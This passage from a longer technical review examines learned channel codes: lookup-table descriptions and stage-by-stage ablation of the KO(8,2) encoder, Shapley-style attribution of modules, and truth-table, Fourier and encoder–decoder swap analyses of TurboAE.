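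The list also shows that KO(8,2) has no very rare inputs. This answers a common objection to methods based on recorded activations, that a rare input might lie far from every cluster and never appear in the sample. The rarest values of u at stage 8 come from the 4 positions out of 128 that have passed through all five earlier networks. Six independent random signs determine the value at each of these positions, so each combination of signs accounts for one in 2,048 recorded inputs. A thousand random messages would produce each combination about 60 times. Shekhar and colleagues describe their sample only as large, but for this encoder even a modest sample would include practically every possible input.

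### From stage 7 to stage 8

Two of the findings that Shekhar and colleagues report are difficult to reconcile. They find that the outputs of g̃₇ at the clusters are comparable in size to the ±1 values the encoder adds them to, and that the inputs to every network, including g̃₈, cluster around (±1, ±1). But half of the u values that enter g̃₈ come directly from the second half of stage 7, where they equal u·v + g̃₇(u, v), so a large output from g̃₇ should normally push them away from ±1. For instance, if u·v = 1, g̃₈ receives 1.6 when g̃₇ returns 0.6, and 0.4 when g̃₇ returns −0.6.

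The sum stays near ±1 only if g̃₇ returns a number close to 0 or close to −2u·v, which reverses the sign of the product. If g̃₇ did this at (−1, −1) and returned about 0 at the other three corners, stage 7 would still write only ±1s, but would compute the logical OR of the two bits instead of their XOR. The clusters at stage 8 would then be tight even though g̃₇ had a large effect.

A remark in the paper's introduction about an encoder that keeps only g̃₇ and g̃₈ may point in this direction. The introduction first calls the inputs to both networks binary, which is certain only for g̃₇. It then counts 12 constants for the two networks and lowers this to 8 because "the support of the functions collapses", the support being the set of inputs that actually occur. (Tripling the values as above gives 4 possible inputs for g̃₇ and up to 12 for g̃₈, so up to 16 in total.) The collapse means that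 different inputs to g̃₈ end up in the same four clusters, but the paper doesn't explain how this happens when g̃₇ has such large outputs.

It is also possible that many inputs to g̃₈ lie well away from ±1 but its curves are flat enough that this doesn't matter. The table would then be accurate because of the small slope rather than the clustering. Or the table may be noticeably inaccurate for these inputs while barely affecting the BER. In that case, ĝ₈ would be a good replacement for g̃₈ in an encoder but a poor description of what g̃₈ computes. The table would be most sensitive to small changes when the output of g̃₇ is close to −u·v, since the sum would be near zero and tiny contributions from the earlier stages would decide which constant the table returns.

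The four constants in ĝ₇ are enough to tell these cases apart. Adding each constant to its product u·v gives four sums, which can be found on the horizontal axis of the plot for g̃₈. The height of each curve at each sum can then be compared with its height at the nearer of +1 and −1, which takes eight comparisons for the two curves. Shekhar and colleagues do not discuss such a comparison, and their BER results cannot replace it, so the accuracy of ĝ₈ within the full encoder remains uncertain. This uncertainty matters more than it would for an earlier stage, because g̃₇ and g̃₈ are the two networks with large outputs.

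### Away from the clusters

The tables leave most of each curve uninterpreted. Shekhar and colleagues argue that only the parts of a function that the encoder uses need an explanation, and for KO(8,2) this argument is sound. No message produces inputs outside the clusters, so two networks that agree on the clusters give the same code even if they differ everywhere else. Training also did not directly shape the curves there, because the loss depends only on outputs for inputs that occur. A bend in a curve around u = 0 would probably be a side effect of how the network interpolates, so it would not help explain the code.

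The unused parts become relevant when somebody moves a network to a different encoder or changes the stages below it. Srivastava and Banerjee do this in HiKO, where they reuse networks from smaller codes. While a complete copied branch stays frozen, its networks receive the same inputs as before, and any tables made for the small code still apply. Once training resumes on that branch, both the networks and their inputs can change, so someone would have to record the activations again.

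HiKO's trainable factor on the classical term could also move the clusters away from ±1. If this factor is 0.8 at two successive stages and the networks' outputs are negligible, u lies near ±1 or ±0.8 after the first stage and near ±1, ±0.8 or ±0.64 after the second. Even if these clusters are very tight, a table with one constant per sign, taken at ±1, would treat three different positions as one. Finding the cluster centres from the recorded inputs and storing a constant for each would fix this.

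In third-order codes v is no longer restricted to ±1, so rounding it also introduces an error. If L limits the slope in both directions, the bound becomes L·(rᵤ + rᵥ), where rᵤ and rᵥ are the largest distances of u and v from their cluster centres. Errors from earlier stages can also grow, since an error of 0.02 in u becomes 0.03 in u·v when v = 1.5. An exact table also becomes impractical. If the tree ends in ordinary full-rate codes, as it does in KO(8,2), the same kind of count gives up to 1.2 billion possible inputs for the last network in a third-order code of length 256. A cluster table for that network might still need only four rows, but it is an open question whether its inputs form clusters. Shekhar and colleagues tested only KO(8,2) and were unsure whether their conclusions would hold even for KO(9,2), another second-order code.

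Recording activations is much less promising for the KO decoder. Its first networks receive the transmitted symbols plus noise, and at −3 dB the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41. Even if every symbol were exactly +1 or −1, the two clusters of received values would merge into a single broad distribution. A table with one entry per sign would discard the magnitude of each received value, which the decoder needs because it indicates how strong the evidence is.

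## Restoring the learned KO modules one at a time

A lookup table describes what a network does, but not whether the code depends on it. To find out, Shekhar and colleagues started from the classical system, RM(8,2) with Dumer's decoder, and restored the learned networks one stage at a time until they had the complete KO(8,2) system. This is ablation in reverse, since each intermediate configuration is the full system with some learned stages removed.

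### Two jumps in performance

The restoration started at stage 8 and worked down to stage 3. Each step added the stage's encoder network g̃ᵢ and its two decoder networks.

| Learned stages | Encoder networks | Decoder networks | BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | RM(8,2) |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Clearly lower |
| 8, 7 | 2 | 4 | Lower again, matches KO(8,2) |
| 8, 7, 6 | 3 | 6 | No significant change |
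| 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4 | 8 | No significant change |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 10 | No significant change |
| All six | 6 | 12 | KO(8,2) |

Two of the six stages account for nearly all of the gain over the classical code. They are also the two stages whose encoder networks have large outputs.

The result also fits what Makkuva and colleagues found about decoding errors. The error-prone RM(7,1) branch joins the codeword at stage 8, so we would expect a learned change to help there. RM(6,1), the branch the decoder decides next, joins at stage 7. If this explains the result, restoring stage 8 should mainly reduce first mistakes in the RM(7,1) branch, and restoring stage 7 those in the RM(6,1) branch. Counting errors per branch for each configuration would test this, but Shekhar and colleagues give only the overall BER.

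Any small difference in BER that remains after two stages is hard to see because the curves are steep. Makkuva and colleagues report that the BER of KO(8,2) falls from 0.00146 at −5 dB to 0.000065 at −4 dB, a factor of about 23. At that slope, a 20% higher BER looks like a sideways shift of only 0.06 dB.

In the same paper, Makkuva and colleagues trained a compressed version, TinyKO, in which every network has a single hidden layer of four units, and reported "almost no loss in reliability". At −4 dB, its BER is 0.000119, 1.8 times that of KO(8,2), which amounts to a shift of about 0.2 dB. Because a description such as "almost no loss" can cover a difference of this size, the ablation rules out a large contribution from stages 3 to 6, but not a small one.

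### An encoder with eight constants

With only stages 7 and 8 learned, and a four-entry table in place of each network, the whole encoder is short enough to write out. Let w be an RM(6,2) codeword, which carries 22 message bits in 64 signs. Let p be an RM(6,1) codeword with 7 message bits, and let q and q′ be the two halves of an RM(7,1) codeword with 8. Before power normalisation, the four quarters of the transmitted codeword are

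- w
- t = w·p + ĝ₇(w, p)
- w·q + ĝ₈(w, q)
- t·q′ + ĝ₈(t, q′).

The two tables together hold eight constants, and the first quarter uses neither table. Shekhar and colleagues found that the encoder with these tables performs very similarly to the original. With ĝ₈ alone, the BER lies between those of RM(8,2) and KO(8,2).

The paper's introduction mentions 12 constants before arriving at 8, but the paper does not derive the 12. The two networks can receive at most 16 inputs in total, and 12 of these belong to g̃₈, so 12 may be the count for that network alone.

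A table with all 16 constants reproduces the two-network encoder exactly, whether or not the values of t lie near ±1. Anyone who doubts the four-entry version of ĝ₈ can use this full table instead, which requires eight more numbers.

The particular values of the eight constants appear to matter. When Shekhar and colleagues replaced them with random constants drawn from a standard normal distribution, the typical distance between codewords fell.

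A rough calculation explains the smaller distance. The average of four independent standard normal numbers has a variance of 1/4, so a random table usually adds the same offset to every message. When carried through the four quarters, these offsets take up about a tenth of the transmitted power on average. They don't help separate the codewords, so the mean squared distance falls by about a tenth and the typical distance by about 5%. Training apparently avoided most of this power loss.

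Arbitrary constants give a similar histogram of distances, so the histogram's shape is not evidence that the learned constants are good. A more useful control would compare BERs after retraining a decoder for each random encoder. The existing decoder has adapted to the learned constants, so almost any other values would probably look bad with it.

Distance alone does not seem to explain the eight constants either. The KO(4,2) codes that Shekhar and colleagues trained for distance were no better than RM(4,2), even with maximum-likelihood decoding.

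### What was paired with what

The stage-by-stage sequence restored each encoder network together with its two decoder networks. Shekhar and colleagues define the configuration with stage 8 restored as the RM(8,2) encoder plus g̃₈, and Dumer's decoder plus the two networks for that stage. Its decoder is learned at the top of the tree and classical below. Restoring the networks together is reasonable because Makkuva and colleagues designed each pair of decoder networks to match one encoder network.

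In the introduction to the 2025 paper, the simplified encoder works with "the learned decoder without any change", which means all twelve decoder networks. But by the definition in the ablation section, a system with stages 7 and 8 restored has only four of them, with 9,092 of the decoder's 27,276 parameters. The two passages may describe separate experiments, or one may be loosely worded.

If the full learned decoder stayed in place throughout, every change in BER would come from the encoder. With the mixed decoder, each jump combines the effects of one encoder network and two decoder networks. The mixed version would support the conclusion that KO(8,2) can do without two thirds of its learned decoder as well.

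The paper does not specify whether the classical stages of a mixed decoder receive log-likelihood ratios, 2y/σ², or the received values y. Dumer's formulas take the ratios, but the KO decoder works on y. The two are practically equal at −3 dB. At −8 dB the ratio is only about a third of y, and LSE(a, b) gives different relative weights when both inputs shrink.

Retraining the KO decoder for the ordinary RM(8,2) encoder brought no gain, so the decoder networks alone cannot cause the jumps. Either the changed signal is enough, or the matching decoder networks are also necessary. Testing the KO encoder with Dumer's decoder would help distinguish these possibilities. The introduction lists both among the recombined parts, but the paper discusses no BER for that pair.

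### One order out of 720

There are 64 possible systems, because each of the six stages can be either learned or classical. The ablation measured seven of them by restoring the learned modules one at a time, in one of 720 possible orders. A different order could in principle lead to a different conclusion about the same modules.

A hypothetical system has two learned modules, A and B. Its BER is 0.010 without them and 0.001 with both. In the redundant case, either module alone lowers the BER to 0.001. In the complementary case, neither module alone lowers it at all. The table shows the reduction in BER that each method would attribute to each module.

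| Method | Redundant: A | Redundant: B | Complementary: A | Complementary: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore A, then B | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Restore B, then A | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Restore one alone | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one from the full system | 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Average over both orders | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

In the redundant case, restoring the modules in only one order makes whichever comes second look useless. Removing each module on its own makes both look useless, even though removing both would raise the BER tenfold. Something similar can happen in language models when other modules compensate for a missing one.

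The last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s. For p modules, the value of module j is

φⱼ = (1/p!) · Σ [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over all p! orders, S is the set of modules that come before j in an order, and V is the performance with only the given modules present. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this to trained networks by treating their units as the players of a game.

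*Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) lists a few properties that make the Shapley value appealing. A unit that never affects the loss gets zero, interchangeable units get equal values, and the values add up to the difference between the full network and one with all those units removed. Restoring units in a single order can give interchangeable units different values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates this with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, where all three variables equal 1 and an absent variable counts as 0. Introducing the variables in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third.

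However, averaging hides the difference between redundant and complementary modules. The two cases have identical Shapley values in the table of methods above, even though an engineer could delete a module only in the redundant case.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) discusses this problem for the inputs of statistical models. In its example, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise. X₁ adds nothing to a prediction that already uses X₃, yet its Shapley value is 1/3 because it helps in the two orders where it comes first. The paper proposes taking the minimum contribution over all orders instead. This minimum is 0 for X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃, which correctly identifies X₃ as the only variable necessary for the prediction.

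The minimum works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. The complementary modules violate this condition, since each has a minimum contribution of zero but the system needs both. Learned codes could easily contain such pairs, because an encoder network may be useless, or even harmful, until the decoder has the matching networks. For a code with only 64 configurations, it seems better to look at all the BERs than to compress them into one number per stage.

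In KO(8,2), the outputs of the encoder networks already settle much of the question about order. Networks g̃₃ to g̃₆ run before g̃₇ and g̃₈, so their inputs do not depend on whether the last two stages are learned. Their outputs are therefore tiny in every one of the 64 configurations, and none of these four encoder networks can be a hidden substitute for g̃₇ or g̃₈. (This argument doesn't cover the decoder networks that returned with them.)

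If the four lower stages are negligible, only four configurations of stages 7 and 8 matter. The ablation tested three of them: restoring neither stage, stage 8 alone, and both. It did not test stage 7 alone. If that configuration matched KO(8,2), stage 8 would be redundant and the encoder would need only four constants. This seems unlikely, because without g̃₈ the encoder still sends the RM(7,1) branch only as a product with u, but one more simulation would settle it.

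The benefit of restoring a module can appear to depend on the order of restoration even when the modules do not interact, because papers plot error rates on a logarithmic scale. In a made-up example, suppose that 1% of blocks fail in the RM(7,1) branch and 0.2% in the RM(6,1) branch, and that each learned stage cuts the failures in its own branch tenfold. The totals ignore the other branches.

| Order | Start | After one stage | After both |
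|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 8, then 7 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Stage 7, then 8 | 1.2% | 1.02% | 0.12% |

In either order, restoring stage 7 prevents 0.18% of blocks from failing. In one order this is a 2.5-fold improvement, which is clearly a jump, but in the other it is a 15% improvement that would barely show on the plot. A report of "two significant jumps" therefore depends on the scale as well as the order. Shapley values computed from the logarithm of the BER would also depend on the scale.

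Measuring all 64 configurations would take little compute. If a failed block contains about ten wrong bits, KO(8,2) fails on roughly one message in 185 at −5 dB, so collecting 400 failed blocks takes about 74,000 messages. All 64 runs would need fewer than five million messages, about as many as in 95 of the 1.1 million training batches. Treating each stage's encoder network and decoder pair as separate modules would give 4,096 configurations, which would still need well under 1% as many messages as training used.

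### Better decoders for the classical code

The ablation starts from RM(8,2) with Dumer's decoder, so its jumps are improvements over a fast but imperfect decoder. Shekhar and colleagues also examined how much of the gap comes from that decoder.

Their argument that Dumer's decoder is already optimal within his recursive scheme is sound for the two formulas. Both give exact log-likelihood ratios, though the one for u assumes that v̂ is correct. If v̂ is wrong, the block has already failed, and a better formula for u could at most reduce the number of wrong bits in it.

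However, *Recursive constructions and their maximum likelihood decoding* (2017) notes that maximum-likelihood decoding performs much better than recursive decoding on long low-rate Reed-Muller codes. Ye and Abbe (2019) describe RPA, a practical way to approach that performance, in *Recursive projection-aggregation decoding of Reed-Muller codes*.

Dumer's decoder first pairs each position in the first half of the codeword with the matching position in the second half and estimates the XOR of each pair, which gives a noisy first-order codeword of length 128. An RM(8,2) codeword allows 255 such pairings, one for each non-zero 8-bit shift of the position labels. RPA decodes the first-order codeword from every pairing. Each position belongs to 255 pairs, each of which gives one vote on its bit. RPA updates the received word according to these votes and repeats the procedure, usually for at most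 four rounds at this length.

RPA therefore does not depend on a single, poorly supported decision about RM(7,1), but its running time grows as n² log n for second-order codes, compared with n log n for Dumer's decoder.

The RPA results that outperformed KO(8,2) in the comparison by Shekhar and colleagues come from Ye and Abbe. RPA achieved them even without list decoding, which keeps several candidate decisions open instead of one.

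RPA is hard to combine with the learned encoder because it relies on the symmetry of Reed-Muller codes, which makes all 255 pairings equally usable. Makkuva and colleagues point out that a KO code trained on the Reed-Muller tree loses its invariance under permutations of the positions. In KO(8,2), the learned networks operate on the pairs that the tree defines, and the other pairings no longer give clean first-order codewords.

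List decoding, by contrast, works with both codes. Makkuva and colleagues added a list of 256 candidates to the trained KO(8,2) decoder without retraining, and the BER improved by about as much as it did for RM(8,2), so the KO code kept its lead. The improvement also means that the ordinary KO decoder falls well short of the best possible decoder for its own codewords. It is unknown whether KO(8,2) would still beat RM(8,2) if both had maximum-likelihood decoding, though the smaller KO(6,1) lost its advantage under that condition.

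### Codes of other sizes

These ablation results all come from KO(8,2). The closest evidence on another size comes from Srivastava and Banerjee's third-order codes, which use networks copied from smaller codes in the lower part of the tree. If the lower stages matter as little there as in KO(8,2), this reuse should improve training more than it improves the final code.

Their results at 0 dB are compatible with that. RM(8,3) had a BER of 0.00084, an early version of the learned code with no copied networks had 0.00062, and the final version had 0.00059, so the early version already had most of the improvement. But its gains were inconsistent across SNRs, and the final version also differed in its network design. Srivastava and Banerjee did not remove or restore individual stages, so their results cannot show which stages the code needs.

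KO(9,2) would be a more direct test. It adds one stage to the top of KO(8,2)'s tree, and Makkuva and colleagues have already trained it. If the gain comes from the branches that the decoder processes first, stages 9 and 8 should matter most, and stage 7 should matter less than it does in KO(8,2). Shekhar and colleagues ask whether their conclusions would hold for this code, but nobody appears to have published the ablation.

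## The TurboAE encoder as truth tables, and swaps of its parts

Each network in the binary version of TurboAE's encoder receives only message bits, so it has an exact truth table of modest size. Researchers worked out these tables in 2022. They also paired the resulting encoders with more than one decoder, which separates the encoder's contribution from the decoder's better than the KO ablation did.

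### Turbo codes and their learned version

A turbo code combines two convolutional codes. A convolutional encoder slides a window along the message and outputs the XOR of certain bits in the window. With the rule xᵢ ⊕ xᵢ₋₂, for example, the message 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, if bits before the start count as 0. Each message bit affects only a few neighbouring outputs, so noise that corrupts those outputs can make the bit unrecoverable.

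The turbo code reduces this risk by encoding the message a second time in a shuffled order. The shuffle, called the interleaver, is a fixed permutation that the sender and receiver both know. At rate 1/3, 100 message bits become three streams of 100 symbols. One stream is the message itself, and the other two come from convolutional encoders, one reading the message in its original order and the other in its shuffled order. Neighbouring bits in one order are usually far apart in the other, so a bit lost in one encoding is rarely lost in the other.

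The BCJR algorithm, named after Bahl, Cocke, Jelinek and Raviv, decodes a single convolutional code optimally. It passes through the received stream once forwards and once backwards, tracks the probability of each encoder state, and returns the probability that each message bit is 1. An encoder that remembers four earlier bits has 16 states. The running time is proportional to message length.

No method handles both orders at once with as little computation as BCJR needs for one. A turbo decoder therefore runs BCJR on one order, passes the new evidence about each bit to a second BCJR decoder for the other order, and repeats this several times. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Channel Coding* (2024) attributes much of the turbo decoder's accuracy to this exchange. Each BCJR step is optimal for its own stream, but the full iterative procedure may not be optimal.

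Jiang, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *Turbo Autoencoder*, replaced all these components with convolutional neural networks. In the encoder, three networks, called blocks, produce the three streams. Blocks 1 and 2 take the message in order, and block 3 takes it shuffled. The decoder has two networks for each of six iterations, and they pass five numbers per message bit between them, compared with one in BCJR. With 100-bit messages, TurboAE matched or beat standard codes at low SNR, but polar codes and low-density parity-check codes were better above 2 dB. Removing the interleaver made TurboAE much worse.

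TurboAE-cont transmits real numbers, while TurboAE-binary transmits only +1s and −1s by taking the sign of each block's output. Taking the sign prevents gradient descent from working, because a small change in a parameter almost never flips the sign. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained the continuous version first, then added the sign step and continued training with an estimated gradient that ignores this step for block outputs between −1 and 1.

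### From nine input bits to 32 rows

Each block has two convolutional layers and a final linear layer. The first layer computes 100 values at every position from five neighbouring message bits. The second computes 100 values from five neighbouring positions of the first layer's output, and the linear layer combines these into one output. Output i can therefore depend only on message bits i−4 to i+4. A block has 600 + 50,100 + 101 = 50,801 parameters, counting weights and biases. Apart from the ends of the message, though, it computes a single function of nine bits, which a table with 2⁹ = 512 rows can represent exactly.

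In 2022, Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues found in *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* that each output of the three trained blocks depends only on bits i−2 to i+2, so each block's truth table needs only 32 rows. The whole encoder, which has about 152,000 parameters, therefore reduces to 96 one-bit table entries, plus the interleaver and some exceptions at the ends.

A table of 32 bits is still not very informative to read, so the team also wrote each one as a formula. Let u₁ to u₅ be the bits in the window, from xᵢ₊₂ down to xᵢ₋₂, and let ū be the opposite of u. The formulas are

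- Block 1: 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ ⊕ ū₂u₃ū₄(1 ⊕ u₁u₅)
- Block 2: u₁ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅
- Block 3: u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ ū₃ū₅.

A parity function is the XOR of a fixed set of bits, and an affine function is a parity function or its negation. Block 2 is a parity function, which is what a textbook convolutional encoder computes. The other two blocks are nonlinear because they also contain products of bits.

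In block 1, the product term equals 1 in only three rows, those where u₂ = 0, u₃ = 1, u₄ = 0, and u₁ and u₅ are not both 1.

| u₁u₂u₃u₄u₅ | Affine part | Block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00100 | 0 | 1 |
| 00101 | 1 | 0 |
| 10100 | 1 | 0 |

On the other 29 rows, block 1 agrees with the affine function 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅. The constant 1 only flips every symbol of the stream, so it doesn't change the distances between codewords. Similar flips separate the code of Ninkovic and Vukobratovic from the Hamming code.

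Fourier analysis expresses this kind of agreement as a number. With bits written as ±1, as in the KO encoder, the parity of a set S of bits is their product χ_S. Any function f of the bits is then a unique weighted sum of these products. The weight of χ_S is its Fourier coefficient,

f̂(S) = average of f·χ_S over all rows = 1 − 2d,

where d is the fraction of rows on which f and the parity differ. Block 1 differs from the plain five-bit parity, without the constant, on 29 of 32 rows. Its coefficient is therefore 1 − 58/32 = −0.8125, and the minus sign accounts for the constant.

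For a function with values ±1, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. Block 2 has one coefficient of 1 and 31 zeros. Block 1 is one parity function, whose coefficient accounts for 66% of the total, plus 31 small corrections with coefficients of size 0.1875 or 0.0625.

Block 3 is different because four affine functions tie as the best approximation of its nonlinear term ū₃ū₅. Each is wrong for a different setting of the two bits.

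| u₃, u₅ | ū₃ū₅ | Solution 1: 0 | Solution 2: 1 ⊕ u₃ | Solution 3: 1 ⊕ u₅ | Solution 4: 1 ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each line of this table stands for eight rows of the full truth table. Every solution therefore differs from block 3 on 8 of 32 rows and has a coefficient of size 1 − 16/32 = 0.5. The squares of these four coefficients add up to 1, so all the other coefficients are zero.

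### Finding the formulas

Anyone can fill in a table of 512 rows by running the network 512 times. Devroye and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted methods that would also work for encoders with too many inputs to enumerate.

They found the five relevant bits by measuring each bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the output when all the bits are random. A bit with influence 0 is irrelevant. In block 3, flipping u₃ changes the output only if u₅ = 0, so u₃ has influence 1/2. For an affine function, every influence is 0 or 1. The five influences in block 1 are 15/16, 13/16, 13/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

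These five numbers determine block 1 completely, up to replacing bits or the output by their opposites. The 32 rows can be seen as the corners of a five-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two rows that differ in one bit. Let T be the set of rows where block 1 differs from its affine part. Flipping any bit changes the affine part, so the output stays the same only along edges with exactly one end in T. The influences imply 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1 such edges in the five directions, or 11 in total. A set of one or two corners has at most 10 edges leading out of it, and a set of 4 to 16 corners has at least 12. T must therefore be three corners joined in a path, and the count for each direction fixes its shape. Devroye and colleagues proved similar results for blocks 2 and 3, but they do not expect influences to identify functions in general.

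Integer programming requires no knowledge of the network's structure. The unknowns are bits that specify which positions in the window enter the XOR. The solver chooses them to minimise disagreement with the block's outputs on a sample of random messages. XOR is not linear in ordinary arithmetic, but for bits the equation a = b ⊕ c holds exactly when

a + b + c ≤ 2, a ≤ b + c, b ≤ a + c and c ≤ a + b.

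The best affine functions disagreed with the three blocks on about 10%, 1.5% and 24.3% of output bits. The truth tables imply 9.4%, 0% and 25%, and the differences come from sampling and the ends of the message. Block 3 has tied solutions, and in an appendix to the preprint by Devroye and colleagues, the solver returned solution 1 with one random message and solution 2 with ten or a hundred. Someone who saw only one of these results might easily have mistaken it for the rule the network learned.

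The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can find all four. It starts with every possible parity of the message bits and splits them into two groups by whether they include the first bit. It estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each group from random queries to the network, discards groups with small sums, and repeats the process on the rest with each subsequent bit. Because all the squares add up to 1, only a few groups are kept in each round.

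In *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023) tried this on one output bit of each block, treating it as a function of all 100 message bits. Reliably estimating one such sum took 200 queries for block 1, 25 for block 2 and 800 for block 3. A full search involves at least a hundred estimates, so it takes thousands of queries, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages. The estimated coefficients were −0.81 for block 1, 1.0 for block 2, and within 0.002 of ±0.5 for the four solutions of block 3. The method required some trial and error because the user must choose a threshold for "large" in advance.

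### Swapping encoders and decoders

In the first swap, Devroye and colleagues paired the exact encoder with an iterative BCJR decoder, which gave a complete code without neural networks. Its BER was lower than TurboAE-binary's at SNRs below 0.5 dB and higher above that. (The preprint had reported a lower BER with BCJR at every SNR.) BCJR is therefore an imperfect substitute for the learned decoder, which also passes more numbers per bit and uses a different network in every iteration.

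Later in 2022, Mulgund and colleagues ran a more systematic set of swaps. They kept TurboAE's interleaver throughout and paired each modified encoder with either a BCJR decoder built for it or a neural decoder. The neural decoders started from TurboAE's trained parameters and received extra training on the modified encoder.

They began with the ends of the message. Outputs 1, 2, 99 and 100 of each block follow their own formulas because the network pads both its input and its hidden layer with zeros. For example, the first output of block 3 is just u₁u₃. Extending the main formulas to these positions made a negligible difference to the BER with either type of decoder. An exact description of the encoder needs the special formulas, but they appear to be side effects of the padding.

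The nonlinear terms seem equally dispensable. When Mulgund and colleagues made all three blocks affine, the encoder had a lower BER than the learned encoder under both decoders if they used solution 3 for block 3, but a higher BER if they used solution 1. Fidelity to block 3 cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for all the solutions.

Influences partly explain this. If one message bit flips, the average number of transmitted symbols that change is the sum of the influences in all three blocks. A larger sum puts the codewords for the original and flipped messages further apart on average.

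| Encoder | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 4.31 | 4 | 4 | 12.31 |
| Affine, solution 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Affine, solution 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Affine, solution 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The totals correctly rank the learned encoder between solutions 1 and 3. But they also rank solution 4 first, whereas solution 3 did better than solution 4 in the simulations. In many decoding errors, the decoder confuses messages that differ in several bits, and this count doesn't include those errors.

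Mulgund and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity is not the main reason for TurboAE's performance and that training did not find the best possible encoder. The success of solution 3 supports both conclusions. They also cite block 3's truth table, which they say has 15 ones and 17 zeros, as a sign of imperfect training. Their formulas give that count for block 1. Block 3 must have 16 ones and 16 zeros because flipping u₁ always changes its output.

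The result agrees with Makkuva and colleagues' result for KO(8,2), where a nonlinear encoder restricted to binary codewords was only slightly better than the Reed-Muller code. In both cases, nonlinearity helped little when the transmitted symbols were binary. This is some evidence about the codes that training produces, but it does not rule out better nonlinear binary codes.

With the same encoder, the fine-tuned neural decoder consistently beat BCJR above 0.5 dB. Based on this and the strong results for affine encoders, the team suggested that TurboAE's performance came from its decoder rather than its encoder.

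### Recursive systematic forms

Classical turbo codes use recursive systematic convolutional (RSC) codes. In a systematic code, one of the output streams is the message itself. A recursive encoder feeds earlier results back into its window, so one message bit can affect all later outputs. TurboAE's blocks process only nine bits at a time, so training could not have produced a recursive encoder.

Mulgund and colleagues therefore converted the encoders by hand. Block 2 outputs b = u₁ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅, where u₁ is the newest bit in the window. This equation can be solved for u₁:

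u₁ = b ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅.

The converted encoder treats b as the message bit, computes u₁ from b and the earlier values, and feeds u₁ to block 1. The first two streams form the same set of pairs as before, but each pair now belongs to a different message, and one stream is the message itself. A theorem guarantees this whenever flipping the newest bit always flips the output of one block, even if the other block is nonlinear. The guarantee does not cover the third stream, which now starts from a shuffled b, so the turbo code as a whole changes and its BER can change too.

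The paper's abstract says that TurboAE performs poorly when converted to an RSC code, yet its list of findings says that the RSC forms outperform TurboAE. The two statements use different comparisons:

| Comparison, with BCJR decoding of the RSC forms | Result |
|---|---|
| RSC forms against their nonrecursive versions | Large improvement, except that solution 1 gets worse |
| RSC forms against the original TurboAE | RSC forms better, except solution 1 |
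| Exact encoder and solution 4 in RSC form against two standard turbo codes | TurboAE-derived codes better above 1.5 dB |
| RSC forms against five random codes in RSC form | One random code better than all of them |

The word "poorly" in the abstract thus refers to the random code. The standard codes are a rather weak benchmark here because they use only two or three earlier bits, while the TurboAE-derived codes use four. The random codes also use four, so they are the more informative comparison.

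In nonrecursive form, all five random codes were worse than the exact encoder and the affine encoders with solutions 3 and 4. Training had evidently found a better code than the typical one the encoder could represent. Much of that advantage disappeared after the conversion, which is understandable because training did not reward a good recursive form. With only five random codes, it's hard to say how common the better ones are, but finding one so quickly suggests they are not very rare. Mulgund and colleagues proposed training an RSC-like encoder directly.

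### Noise with heavy tails

Jiang and colleagues also reported that TurboAE does well on channels other than the AWGN channel. In one test, they drew the noise from a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution with the same variance.

Mulgund and colleagues repeated this test without retraining TurboAE for the new noise. TurboAE clearly outperformed BCJR decoders that assumed Gaussian noise, but did clearly worse than BCJR decoders that were given the correct noise distribution.

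If the receiver gets the value 6 for a symbol at 0 dB, the Gaussian formula gives odds of e¹² to 1, about 160,000 to 1, that the sender transmitted +1 rather than −1. Under the t-distribution, the odds are only (50/26)², about 3.7 to 1, because a value so far from both symbols must contain a lot of noise either way. A decoder that applies the Gaussian formula to t-distributed noise treats such outliers as near-certain evidence, and a few of them can outweigh all the other evidence about a bit.

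The learned decoder is thus more robust than BCJR if neither is adjusted for the change in noise. If the change is known, BCJR can be adjusted immediately, whereas the neural decoder would need retraining. The swap shows that the advantage reported in 2019 came largely from running BCJR with the wrong noise model.

### Training a table directly

The tables described so far and the four-entry tables for KO(8,2) come from already trained networks. In 2023, Devroye and colleagues instead trained the table entries directly.

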